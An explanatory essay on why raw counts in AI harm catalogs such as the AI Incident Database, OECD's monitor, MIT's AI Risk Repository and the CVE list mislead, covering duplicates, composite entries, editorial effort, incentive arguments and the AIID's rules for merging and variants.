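# How growth metrics distort catalogs of AI harms and incidents

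## What the catalogs count and how a count can mislead

Catalogs of AI harm are public collections that give each reported failure, misuse or weakness of an AI system its own numbered record. The idea comes from aviation, where authorities collect accounts of accidents and near misses so that other operators can avoid them, and from computer security, where engineers keep a shared list of known software flaws. The best-known AI collection began as a spreadsheet in 2018, as McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

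People cite the size of these catalogs as evidence about risk. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the largest news-based one. OECD's *AI Incidents*, an overview page, reports "an exponential increase in AI incidents" in the existing data, but says in the same sentence that incidents in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the whole. A rising total can mean that AI is hurting more people, but it can also mean that journalists are writing more, that editors are searching harder, or that a catalog lists the same event twice. Some critics suspect that near-copies accumulate because a bigger catalog looks more authoritative. That is a hypothesis about motives, and duplicates inflate the count whether or not it is true.

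### The kinds of catalog

Anyone may send the AI Incident Database (AIID) a news article, court filing or social media post about an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and human editors decide what becomes an entry. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the highest entry number issued by the end of July 2026 was 1618. The number of live entries can be smaller, since editors retire a number when they merge two records.

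The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is mostly automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the groups. AIM listed about 19,533 "incidents & hazards" when its newest entries were dated 1 December 2026. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. One hazard on the December page is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center into orbit. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards earlier in the year, so more than a third of the total described no actual harm. The total can also fall. In September 2026, it stood at about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated the 14th, and at about 17,048 when the newest was dated the 16th. The cause of the drop is unclear.

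AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository kept as an open spreadsheet. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so its entries differ in kind from those in the AIID.

Other catalogs list weaknesses instead of harms. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known software flaw a single CVE ID so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Its list contains hundreds of thousands of records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that CVE served as a model for the AIID and for the much smaller AI Vulnerability Database, a registry of flaws in AI systems. Red-team test sets contain from a few hundred to many thousands of prompts that try to make a model misbehave, and leaderboards rank models or attackers by how often such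 prompts succeed.

Totals from different catalogs cannot be summed into a grand total. McGregor put the number of organizations tracking AI or algorithmic incidents at about seven, with roughly five more running vulnerability databases and sixteen working in threat intelligence. Many of them rely on the same news reports. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources, so adding their totals would count many events twice even if neither catalog contained errors.

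### Reports, entries and events

A report is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An entry is one numbered record in a catalog, and people count entries when they quote the catalog's size. An event is what happened in the world. Atherton and McGregor (2026) make the same distinction for their editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, where a report is evidence and an entry is the editors' short account of the event behind it.

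Counting reports as incidents produces a large error. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports, nearly five for each. McGregor's mid-May 2026 figure of 6,173 is also a number of reports. Nine days earlier, the highest incident number in the Atherton roundup for February to April was 1470. Quoting 6,173 as the number of incidents would therefore overstate the catalog's size about fourfold, even with no duplicates.

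The count of entries can itself be wrong. In an invented example, a man follows a chatbot's false financial advice, loses $20,000 and sues the company that runs the chatbot. Five newspapers cover the lawsuit. The bad advice and the resulting loss are one event with five reports, so a careful editor makes one entry and attaches all five articles to it.

Suppose the fifth newspaper publishes a month after the others, and the catalog opens a new entry for its article. That entry is a duplicate, because the event already had one. Then a second customer, who lost money on the same advice from the same chatbot, joins the lawsuit and gets an entry too. His loss is real, but the record of it is hard to tell from the first man's. His entry is a near-duplicate, and whether it counts separately depends on the catalog's rule. (The AIID has a rule for such cases and calls them variants.) Later, one of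 the newspapers opens a long feature on bad financial advice from chatbots with the lawsuit. An entry made from that feature is a composite narrative, which describes a pattern, warning or trend rather than a particular event, and it brings the catalog to four entries when two people have lost money.

Real listings contain similar cases. One entry that AIM dated 1 December 2026 describes an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks. Another with the same date covers what looks like the same breach, together with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network. If so, the breach has two entries, and the second combines it with a separate event. The OECD listing for early November also contains composite narratives. One entry covers a survey of workers whom employers replaced with AI and later asked back, and another covers a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000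 jobs over fifteen years.

A close resemblance between two entries is weak evidence that they are duplicates. AIID entries 1567 and 1568 each describe a delivery robot that reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, but the crashes happened two days apart and the robots belonged to different companies. A program that compared only titles might well merge the entries and drop a real event from the catalog.

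It is also not always obvious what counts as one event. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped to produce false accusations of tax fraud against many families over several years. An editor can treat that as one event or as one for each family. AIID editors often choose the larger unit. For example, entry 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, yet it adds one to the total, the same as an entry about a single robot in a bus shelter. Even a catalog with no duplicates therefore counts episodes of very different sizes, and its total is a poor guide to how many people AI has harmed.

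### The arithmetic of a count

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count from any source runs together at least three quantities. One is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, which analysts usually have to estimate from partial data such as user numbers. Another is the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. The last is the propensity of people to notice and report incidents. Their paper also describes how a single incident can break up into several entries, but duplication is not one of the quantities on their list. Adding it gives a product of four factors:

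**count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of events recorded × entries per event**

The added fourth factor, entries per event, is the average number of entries a catalog holds for each real event it has recorded. A value of 1.0 means no duplication.

The equation holds by definition. Harm per unit of exposure is events divided by exposure, the share recorded is recorded events divided by all events, and entries per event is entries divided by recorded events. Multiplying these three ratios by exposure cancels everything except the number of entries. For example, a fleet of robotaxis that makes a million trips in a year, with one harmful event per 10,000 trips, has 100 harmful events. If a catalog records half of them, or 50, and averages 1.4 entries for each, it contains 70 entries.

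Composite narratives fit the equation badly because they don't describe actual events. An analyst has to remove them before calculating entries per event, or they will raise that figure and be mistaken for duplicates. For catalogs of weaknesses, such as vulnerability lists or sets of attack prompts, the number of distinct flaws or attacks that exist replaces the first two factors. The other two stay the same.

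Duplicate entries distort a catalog's trend only when the rate of duplication changes. Suppose 100 events occur in each of two years, and the catalog records half of them each year. In the first year it has no duplicates, so the count is 50. In the second it averages 1.4 entries per recorded event, so the count is 70. The catalog shows a 40% increase even though the number of events hasn't changed. If it had averaged 1.4 entries per recorded event in both years, the count would have been 70 each time, which overstates the number of recorded events but correctly shows no trend.

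| What changes between the years | Events | Share recorded | Entries per event | Count | Change in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication grows | 100 → 100 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.4 | 50 → 70 | +40% |
| Nothing; duplication is steady | 100 → 100 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 70 → 70 | 0 |
| Editors search harder | 100 → 100 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 50 → 70 | +40% |
| Harm grows while editors merge duplicates | 100 → 140 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 70 → 70 | 0 |

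The cases of growing duplication and harder searching produce identical counts, so nobody could tell them apart from the totals alone. The bottom row shows the opposite danger, where harm rises by 40% but a clean-up of the catalog hides the entire increase.

Searching harder raises the AIID's count. Atherton's roundups list 109 new incident numbers for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July, an increase of 36%. At least fifteen of the later batch concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos and then worked backward through the local press. Without those fifteen the increase is 22%, but that comparison is still skewed because the earlier quarter included a similar search of Balkan news sources. Some of the new entries are backfill for events in earlier years, including one dated January 2020. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as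 a measure of how often harm occurred. The count also depends heavily on Atherton's own reading. The AIID's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, which is more than half the total of incident numbers issued by July 2026.

A change in method can alter both the share of events recorded and the number of entries per event at once. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* dates the current procedure to November 2024, so any difference between counts from before and after that month may partly reflect the change in procedure.

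In every row of the table, the catalog holds fewer entries than there were events. A catalog can contain duplicates and still undercount. By the equation, it overcounts only when the share of events it records, multiplied by the average number of entries per recorded event, is greater than one. A catalog that records half of all events would need an average of more than two entries per recorded event to overcount, and one that records a twentieth would need more than twenty.

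The share recorded may well be that low for many kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fall within the database's scope. The losses compound, so if 80% of cases passed each filter (a hypothetical and rather generous figure), only 26% would be recorded in the database.

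The paper concludes from this that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound "for most forms of harm". The qualification is needed because the bound may fail for the harms most likely to pass every filter. These are sudden, dramatic harms with an English-speaking victim and an obvious AI system, such as a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates. A catalog may record nearly all of them, and then a modest amount of duplication is enough to push the count above the number of events. Newspapers also return to these stories for months, which gives a catalog more chances to enter them again.

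## The argument that catalogs are rewarded for size

An editor can avoid a duplicate by attaching a late article to the existing entry, or remove one by merging the two. The incentive argument tries to explain why that might not happen. It runs in four steps:

1. Users, funders and journalists treat a catalog's size as a sign of its quality.
2. The people who run catalogs, and those who contribute to them, know this.
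3. Merging entries takes work, and all the editor gets for it is a smaller total.
4. Editors therefore leave duplicates in place, or contributors create them.

The conclusion could be false even if the first three steps are true, because a catalog's reputation also depends on its accuracy. A journalist who finds the same lawsuit listed twice may stop trusting the rest of the list. The argument works only if whoever decides whether to merge entries thinks the reward for size outweighs that risk. The conclusion also covers both leaving a duplicate alone, which takes no effort and may be unintentional, and splitting one event into two entries to raise a total, which is cheating. Evidence that maintainers neglected duplicates doesn't show that they cheated.

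### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Officials had found stable statistical relationships, such as one between the money supply and interest rates, and hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart observed that such relationships tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. Likewise, a catalog's size may be a fair sign of diligent editing as long as nobody gains from it. Once donors and journalists reward size, people have a reason to increase it by other means, and it becomes a less reliable sign of the catalog's quality.

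In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly in the 1970s that the more decision-makers rely on a social statistic, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This pressure pushes the statistic toward whatever number the people in charge want. In one of Campbell's examples, they wanted a lower number, the opposite of what the catalog hypothesis assumes. When the Nixon administration cracked down on crime, police recorded fewer offenses and moved others into less serious categories.

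The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this process in American law schools for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Schools shifted money toward whatever the formula for the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking rewarded, and some gamed the figures, for example by giving temporary jobs to graduates who would otherwise have counted as unemployed. Applicants consulted that one prominent ranking every year, whereas comparisons between AI catalogs are scattered through papers and web pages, so the same theory predicts a weaker effect on the catalogs.

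In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel argued that sociologists should treat crime rates as products of the offices that compile them, rather than as flawed measures of how much crime there is. In their view, a crime rate records what police and courts did when they defined, classified and wrote down people's conduct. By the same reasoning, an incident total is primarily a record of editors' work. This suggests a rival explanation for duplicates, which can result from how a catalog's staff take in reports even if nobody wants a bigger number.

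If people keep duplicates for prestige, the duplicates should be most common among the entries counted in whichever total the catalog advertises. If they keep them out of routine, duplicates should be most common where reports arrive quickly and the rules are vague, whether or not anyone quotes the total.

### How the AI Incident Database presents itself

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the AIID's founder, calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Readers could easily take that to mean that its count is a measurement. But the achievements he lists are about influence, and he doesn't mention the number of entries. *The Guardian* used the database's analysis in a story on deepfake fraud, the OECD built its reporting framework partly on the database's foundations, and the team published a series of research papers. He also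 writes that the database "still constantly refines" its criteria for what to take in, which is sensible editing but awkward for a standard measure.

McGregor's talk at the National Institute of Standards and Technology a month earlier is better evidence that the AIID advertises its size. He put the figure of 6,173 reports in the title and repeated it on slide after slide, as "6,173 debates", "6,173 training examples" and "6,173 discussions" over eight years. These phrases present the number as a measure of how much work the editors have done.

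This figure gives an editor no reason to keep duplicate entries. It counts reports, and when an editor merges two entries, the surviving one can keep the reports from both, so the total in the title would stay at 6,173. A merge doesn't lower the highest incident number either. It lowers only the count of live entries. The third step of the argument, that merging shrinks the total, therefore depends on which total people quote.

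Outsiders sometimes cite the largest figure available for a catalog. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced MIT's catalog of AI risks described by researchers and institutions, says the AI Incident Database (AIID) "now includes over 3,000 real-world instances" of harm or near harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 incidents and 4,406 reports in the AIID in January 2025, so the figure of 3,000 is almost certainly an older count of reports. The mistake may be innocent, but it made the database look more than three times as large as it was.

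### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The repository is the clearest case of a catalog known by its total. Its home page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, calls it a "living database of over 1700 AI risks". The journal version, *The AI risk repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), gives the exact figure as 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. New releases come with numbers too. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 new risk categories in December 2025. The total had been 1,612, so the net increase was only 113. The team either removed some older entries or counted the new ones differently.

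An entry here is a category or subcategory of risk from one source document. Slattery and colleagues copied each entry as the source presented it, with quotations and page numbers, and they describe no step for merging entries that overlap. The overlap is considerable. Their 65 documents include three taxonomies from 2021, 2022 and 2023 by overlapping teams led by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, and the paper calls these similar. When a document has both a broad heading, such as privacy risks, and a narrower one beneath it, such as leaks of sensitive information, the total includes both. About 59% of the documents contain at least one entry on compromised privacy, so that subject alone has more than thirty entries. The total of 1,612 also includes 87 entries that the team left out of its classification because they didn't meet its definition of a risk.

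The repository's rule is one entry for each category in each document, so by that rule none of this is duplication. The project exists to show how different authors divide up the subject, and a user who wants to know which frameworks cover privacy needs to see every one that does. If the team merged thirty descriptions into one, that information would disappear. Instead, the team handles the overlap by grouping the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For a reader who wants to know how many different kinds of risk there are, 24 is a better answer than 1,725, although the subdomains are surely too coarse.

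The number becomes misleading when people repeat it without the rule behind it. Slattery and colleagues say in their abstract that they "extracted" the risks from taxonomies, and they don't call them unique, but others do. OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* (2024), a trade press item, pointed readers to a report on "700+ unique AI risks". Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's note to its readers, described the later total as "1,612 unique risk entries". Each entry may well be unique as a record, but most readers will take the figure to mean 1,612 different dangers.

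Some users connect size with quality. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page prints six testimonials, and two of them cite the number of risks. Geoffrey Schaefer of the defense contractor Leidos mentions "over 1,600 risks" from 65 frameworks and immediately calls the robustness of the work impressive. Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, praises the "rigorous cataloging" of 1,600+ risks. The other four praise qualities such as structure, clarity and transparency. The initiative chose which comments to print, so they are better evidence of what it wants to advertise than of what most users believe. The page also lists more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations. But it still gave the number of risks as "more than 1,600" months after the total passed 1,700, and a team preoccupied with that number would probably have updated it.

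Rao and colleagues show that a team can advertise size and still remove duplicates. They collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the information sheets that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers often copy these sheets from one another, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. After the team set aside blank templates and cross-references, the cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The team then discarded copied cards and used software to match similar phrases, which left 3,588 mentions. The software had missed many overlaps, so one author went through the list by hand and another checked the deletions. The finished catalog has 2,863 risks, about a thirteenth of the 37,401 mentions.

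The team said it reviewed the entries by hand "to enhance the dataset's credibility". In the same paper, it describes its catalog as the largest of the three it compares, ahead of the MIT repository, which it puts at 967 risks, and the AIID, with 869 incidents. That ranking means little, since it compares phrases from model cards with categories from academic papers and real-world events. But the team merged duplicates even though it evidently cared about size. It was preparing the dataset for an academic paper, and a reviewer could have objected to obvious copies. An editor who adds entries every week may feel less pressure to remove them.

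Self-descriptions like these can show that maintainers advertise size and that some users repeat it, which supports the first two steps of the argument. They can't show that anyone keeps duplicates to make a catalog look larger, because maintainers might advertise size whether or not they merge duplicates carefully.

### CVE counts as academic credentials

Computer security offers better evidence about motives, because there the reward goes to individuals. A CVE ID identifies a flaw but doesn't prove that it is serious. In *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) investigated whether academics have come to treat CVE IDs as a mark of impact. They counted papers, checked what happened to the flaws, and conducted a survey.

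The researchers searched 7,785 papers from four leading security conferences between 1999 and 2024. The share that mentioned at least one CVE ID rose from 10.7% in 2010–2014 to 18.7% in 2020–2024. A mention may be just a citation, so the researchers also examined 304 papers from the last five years that claimed CVE IDs as their own results. These papers claimed 1,803 IDs in total. The median paper claimed three, but 54 papers claimed ten or more, and two claimed 71 each.

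At least two of four security researchers then traced the outcome of each claimed flaw. The software's maintainers had fixed or confirmed 66% of them. Nearly half of the remaining 34% were records whose details were not yet public, and some of the rest concerned abandoned software that nobody was left to fix, so the 34% is not a rate of bogus claims. Maintainers had openly opposed only 52 of the claims, or 2.9%.

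The study found that in some cases researchers had obtained several CVE IDs for what was essentially one bug, for example when two inputs crashed a program and a single code change fixed both. Schloegel and colleagues see this as part of a broader pattern of "creating as many CVEs as possible", but they didn't measure how common it was and give no figure for entries per flaw. They had no category for duplicates among their seven outcomes, and they counted a redundant ID as fixed unless the maintainers had objected to it.

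The timing of some claims also suggests a motive. One group of researchers claimed three CVE IDs for supposed flaws that the developers had already dismissed as invalid, and did so months before the first deadline at which their paper could have been submitted. The team studying these claims infers that some reports may have been filed mainly to get the ID. This evidence is circumstantial, but it points to a motive more directly than anything in the AI catalogs' descriptions of themselves.

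For the survey, the team wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the conferences' 2023 review committees and asked them to pass the questions on to their research groups. Of the 103 people who completed it, 102 had dealt with CVE IDs before and answered the main questions. About 71% said they try to obtain IDs for the flaws they find, and 76% thought IDs help show the practical relevance of their work. Slightly more than half wrongly believed that someone must verify a flaw before it can get an ID. These respondents were more likely to think CVE IDs had helped get their papers accepted.

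Of the respondents, 68% said that CVE IDs improve their impression of a paper when they review it. From this the team calculates a 99% chance that at least one of a paper's four reviewers will be favorably impressed, since the chance that all four are unmoved is 0.32⁴, or about 1%. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' attitudes are independent, which is doubtful when conferences match papers to specialists in the same field. A better impression also doesn't guarantee acceptance, but at one 2024 conference, CVE IDs were among the published reasons for accepting five of the 19 papers that claimed them. In the survey, 67% of respondents opposed letting CVE IDs influence acceptance, and only 10% were in favor.

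In an experiment within the survey, participants rated the real-world impact of an invented paper from an excerpt of its abstract, before they knew the subject of the study. Half read that the method had found "several CVEs" and half that it had found "several vulnerabilities". The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), which counts against an unconscious bias toward the CVE label. The experiment provides little evidence about size, because both versions used the word "several". A test of the catalog hypothesis would compare an abstract that reports five flaws with one that reports fifty.

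In one survey question, the team asked how well various kinds of evidence demonstrate real-world impact. Of the 102 respondents, 52 agreed that a high number of bugs demonstrates it, and 28 disagreed. By comparison, 98 agreed that testing on popular software does, and 45 agreed that CVE IDs do. Security academics therefore take quantity as a sign of quality, but a fairly weak one.

How much of this applies to AI incident catalogs depends on who gets the reward. A researcher with ten CVE IDs may get a paper published, whereas the CVE Program gains little from one more record among hundreds of thousands. The study therefore supports the idea that contributors create duplicates, but it offers almost no evidence on whether maintainers protect a total. Few people can build a career on sending news articles to the AIID, where the nearest thing to a personal score is the contributor tally on the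 *About* page. Catalogs of attacks on AI models are a closer parallel, because bug-bounty programs may rank people by what they find.

### Other reasons for duplicates, and for missing entries

Duplicates would be common even if nobody cared about a catalog's size. Software can collect and sort articles for very little money, but a person still has to read two entries closely to decide whether they describe the same event, so unchecked entries pile up. The OECD's monitor is the obvious place to expect this because it is mostly automated. However, its total dropped in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to keep the number high.

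A shortage of editors has the same effect. The AIID relies heavily on Atherton, and comparing old entries leaves Atherton less time to add new ones. The MIT group faces a similar problem with its AI Incident Tracker, which sorts AIID incidents by type and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models do this work because the volume of reports makes human review "increasingly impractical". The tracker only classifies existing incidents, so it can't inflate the AIID's count. But if people have no time to classify incidents, they probably have little time to compare them.

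That update also shows how far careful readers can disagree. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of the harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the level of risk under European law. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and neither task involved deciding whether two entries describe one event. But editors make the same kind of judgment when they decide whether several families' losses are one event, and they often have only incomplete news reports to go on. So some apparent duplicates will come from honest disagreements about where an event ends.

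In other cases, separate entries are more useful. Two customers who lose money on the same chatbot's advice may have different lawyers, losses and court outcomes, and an engineer who wants to prevent a third case may need the details of both. Merging the entries would make the total tidier but the catalog harder to search. The same reasoning justifies the overlapping entries in the MIT repository.

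Other incentives keep entries out of catalogs. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor argues that companies know the most about how their AI systems fail but have the strongest reason not to write it down, because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the record in court. Some respondents to the CVE survey likewise said that software vendors avoid issuing IDs for their own products because a long list of flaws looks bad. As with Campbell's crime statistics, people who are embarrassed by a number try to keep it low. Prestige may therefore add second entries for well-known events while fear of liability keeps other events out.

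There is also some evidence that funders reward more than growth. The tracker study checked accuracy, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative paid for part of it with support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. One grant isn't enough to establish what funders generally prefer, but it shows that a group can raise money to check entries as well as to add them.

There is little direct evidence about motives. Schloegel and colleagues surveyed people who seek CVE IDs and people who judge papers that claim them, but not the people who run catalogs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that one of its research fellows, Peter Vartarian, is leading the first field-wide study of how people interact with AI incident databases. Such a study could test whether users trust bigger catalogs more. Testing maintainers' motives would require dated editing logs. If known duplicates remained until a new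 editor arrived and quickly merged them, the delay was probably due to a lack of labor. If editors had time to merge them but waited until after an annual report or a grant application, that would be the first direct support for the incentive argument.

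## What the AI Incident Database's written rules say about duplicates

The AIID's public written rules set out how editors should treat duplicates. Editing logs would show whether editors follow them. Atherton and McGregor issued Version 2 of their guide, the current version, on 1 October 2026. They present its rules as defaults, so an editor may depart from one if applying it strictly would make a record less accurate, harder to follow or less fair to the evidence. Most of the rules hold the number of entries down, but a few can raise it.

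### From an article to an entry

An editor who receives an article has to search the database before creating an entry. Atherton and McGregor recommend searching for the people, companies, systems and places involved, along with alternate spellings, the names of court cases and distinctive phrases from the article. The editor then attaches the article to the event's existing entry, or creates one if the event is new. An editor who can't tell whether the event is new should keep the article and ask for a review instead of guessing. The publication checklist includes another check for whether the event is already in the database.

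The rule for what belongs to the same event is broad. Later articles go into the existing entry even if they add victims or correct the figures, as do lawsuits, fines and apologies that follow from the event. In one of the guide's examples, a local report describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, and a regulator's later notice of an investigation goes into the same entry. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AIID, McGregor already grouped several reports under one incident number and expected a single entry on flight safety to collect thousands of them.

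Composite narratives should mostly stay out of the incident total. If a study reports a pattern without identifying particular events, editors put it on a separate list of "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed that list because reports that didn't qualify as incidents were piling up in the review queue. At least nine of them were about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and the editors had held these back until someone documented a case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian.

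The boundary between incidents and issues seems to have moved. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to index some harms to society as incidents even when no individual victim could be identified. Their example was entry 348, on YouTube's reported tendency to recommend election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. Under Version 2, a statistical disparity without identifiable events is an issue, so an editor might classify the same material differently today. Atherton and McGregor apply the new rules to new entries and to old ones that editors are revising, and want any broader clean-up to be planned as a project. The catalog therefore probably contains entries made under different rules.

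Under Version 2, the hypothetical lawsuit over a chatbot's financial advice would produce one entry instead of four. The fifth newspaper's late article would be added to the existing entry. The long feature on bad advice from chatbots would be classified as an issue or added as another report on the lawsuit. The second customer would be treated as either another victim of the same event or a variant of it, and normally wouldn't get a new incident number either way. The rules remove the duplicate and the composite narrative, but they also produce a total of one incident when two people have lost money.

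### Variants keep repeated failures out of the total

McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced variants in the same 2022 paper, mainly because of a shortage of labor. If a checkpoint system misidentified hundreds of people and someone reported every case, an editor would have to process each one. "Human capacities to index incident data will quickly be overwhelmed", they warned. They proposed numbering such cases under the first incident, so that the third variant of entry 700 would be AIID:700.3.

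In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues said the database held just over 400 incidents in December 2022, and predicted that generative AI would soon make the growth curve "vertical". Instead, the AIID issued about 1,200 more incident numbers by the end of July 2026, or a little under 30 a month. That rate probably depends more on how much a few editors can process than on how often generative AI causes harm.

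Paeth and colleagues later called the underlying problem "multiplicity". One AI system can harm many people in nearly the same way, and even a small error rate in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of users. News coverage often makes the cases hard to separate. Entry 711, for example, concerns a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. An editor who has only a report on the investigation may not know enough about each crash to give it an entry, or to check whether it already has one.

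To qualify as a variant under Version 2, a distinct event should normally meet three conditions:

- It involves the same AI system as the known incident.
- It has substantially similar causes.
- It produces substantially similar harm.

If the system involved in one of two events is unknown, Atherton and McGregor prefer to give each event its own entry and link the two as related. Editors may also create a new entry for an event that meets all three conditions if grouping it with the earlier one would obscure different actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. The AI Incident Database tells visitors that it groups a variant under the first reported incident "instead of listing it separately".

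Variants can push entries per event below 1.0. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 50 people and editors record one incident with 49 variants, the catalog has one entry for 50 recorded events, or 0.02 entries per event. Anyone who counts only incidents will undercount even the harms the editors know about.

This rule also suggests that the team's main aim was not a large incident total, since it chose to stop numbering most new cases separately just before it expected a flood of them. But McGregor and colleagues may still have wanted a large collection of variants, because they hoped these would form large datasets of harmful outputs that companies could use for safety tests.

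### Campaigns can have more than one entry

A coordinated campaign may be one incident if the source presents it as a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Atherton and McGregor usually prefer separate entries when different victims, dates, countries or methods are independently documented and useful to people searching the database. They also allow one entry for the campaign and another for an event within it. The same article may support both entries, and editors link them as related but treat neither as a duplicate.

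The AIID had entries at both levels before Version 2. Paeth and colleagues mention one on Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine and another on a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, in a Russian disinformation campaign. Both entries are useful, since a researcher may want the history of the campaign or the details of the deepfake. But if the deepfake was part of the broader campaign, the total includes it twice.

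This overlap is deliberate, and it can raise entries per event above 1.0 even when every editor follows the rules. Atherton and McGregor limit it by saying that editors shouldn't create smaller entries "merely to multiply records for every post, image, transaction, or target". The smaller event needs its own documentation, and its entry has to be useful to someone searching. Usefulness is a matter of judgment, so two careful editors could easily split the same campaign differently.

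### Finding duplicates that get through

When editors discover that two entries describe the same event, they retire one entry's number and redirect it to the other entry. Links to the old number still work, and only one active record remains.

The guide has much less on how to find such pairs. Atherton and McGregor give detailed instructions for merging duplicate records of companies, people and systems, with a tool that suggests pairs with similar names and a list of checks to make afterward, but no comparable procedure for merging incidents. Their priorities for auditing old records include duplicate companies, weak dates and overconfident titles, but not duplicate incidents. The rules are therefore much better at catching duplicates at intake than afterward, and a duplicate missed by the first search may stay until someone happens to notice it.

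Software helps with the first search. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes a tool the three built as students at Oregon State University, partly to stop the database from accepting the same incident more than once. A language model called Longformer converts a new article into a list of numbers that represents its content. The tool compares this list with one for each incident, averaged from the articles already attached to that incident, and shows the editor the closest incidents.

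The team tested the tool by removing reports from the database one at a time and checking whether it matched each to its original incident. It did so about 94% of the time. Every report in the test belonged to an existing incident, so the result doesn't show how well the tool helps an editor recognize a new event. The team also treated the editors' past decisions as correct. If an event already had two entries and the tool matched a report to the one the editors hadn't chosen, that would count as a mistake.

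Broce and colleagues noticed that incidents with few reports might be less likely to get high similarity scores. This would matter because editors can also easily miss a little-known event with one article. The AI Incident Database's page for an incident in which scammers used AI images of a missing dog may show the problem. Editors had linked it by hand to an almost identical scam that had one report. The page's automatic suggestions were incidents involving a security robot that ran over a child, an Alexa speaker that responded to background sounds, and a passport checker that misread an Asian man's eyes. Those incidents date from 2015 and 2016, and each has at least 20 reports. This is only one page, and the site may show a default list when it has no real matches, so the example doesn't measure how the tool performs overall.

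Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested newer models on AIID data from October 2024. Their best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98% of the time when given the full text, but only 77% when given just titles. This test has the same limitation, since every report belonged to a known incident. Russo and colleagues say the final matching of reports to incidents was still done by hand, and they hadn't yet tried their model in the editors' daily work.

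### The rules applied to 148 entries

The batch of 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026 can be used to test these rules. Editors created the entries before Version 2 came out, but Atherton and McGregor say that the new version reflects established practice.

Most of the events in the batch happened before the quarter began. In Atherton's published list, 88 entries have a date before May 2026, 56 have a date in May, June or July, and four have no date. Fifty-three of the 88 are from before 2026, so they raise the totals for earlier years. Some dates are approximate. Two unrelated entries, about a cryptocurrency scam and cameras in trucks, are both dated 1 January 2020, which probably means some time that year.

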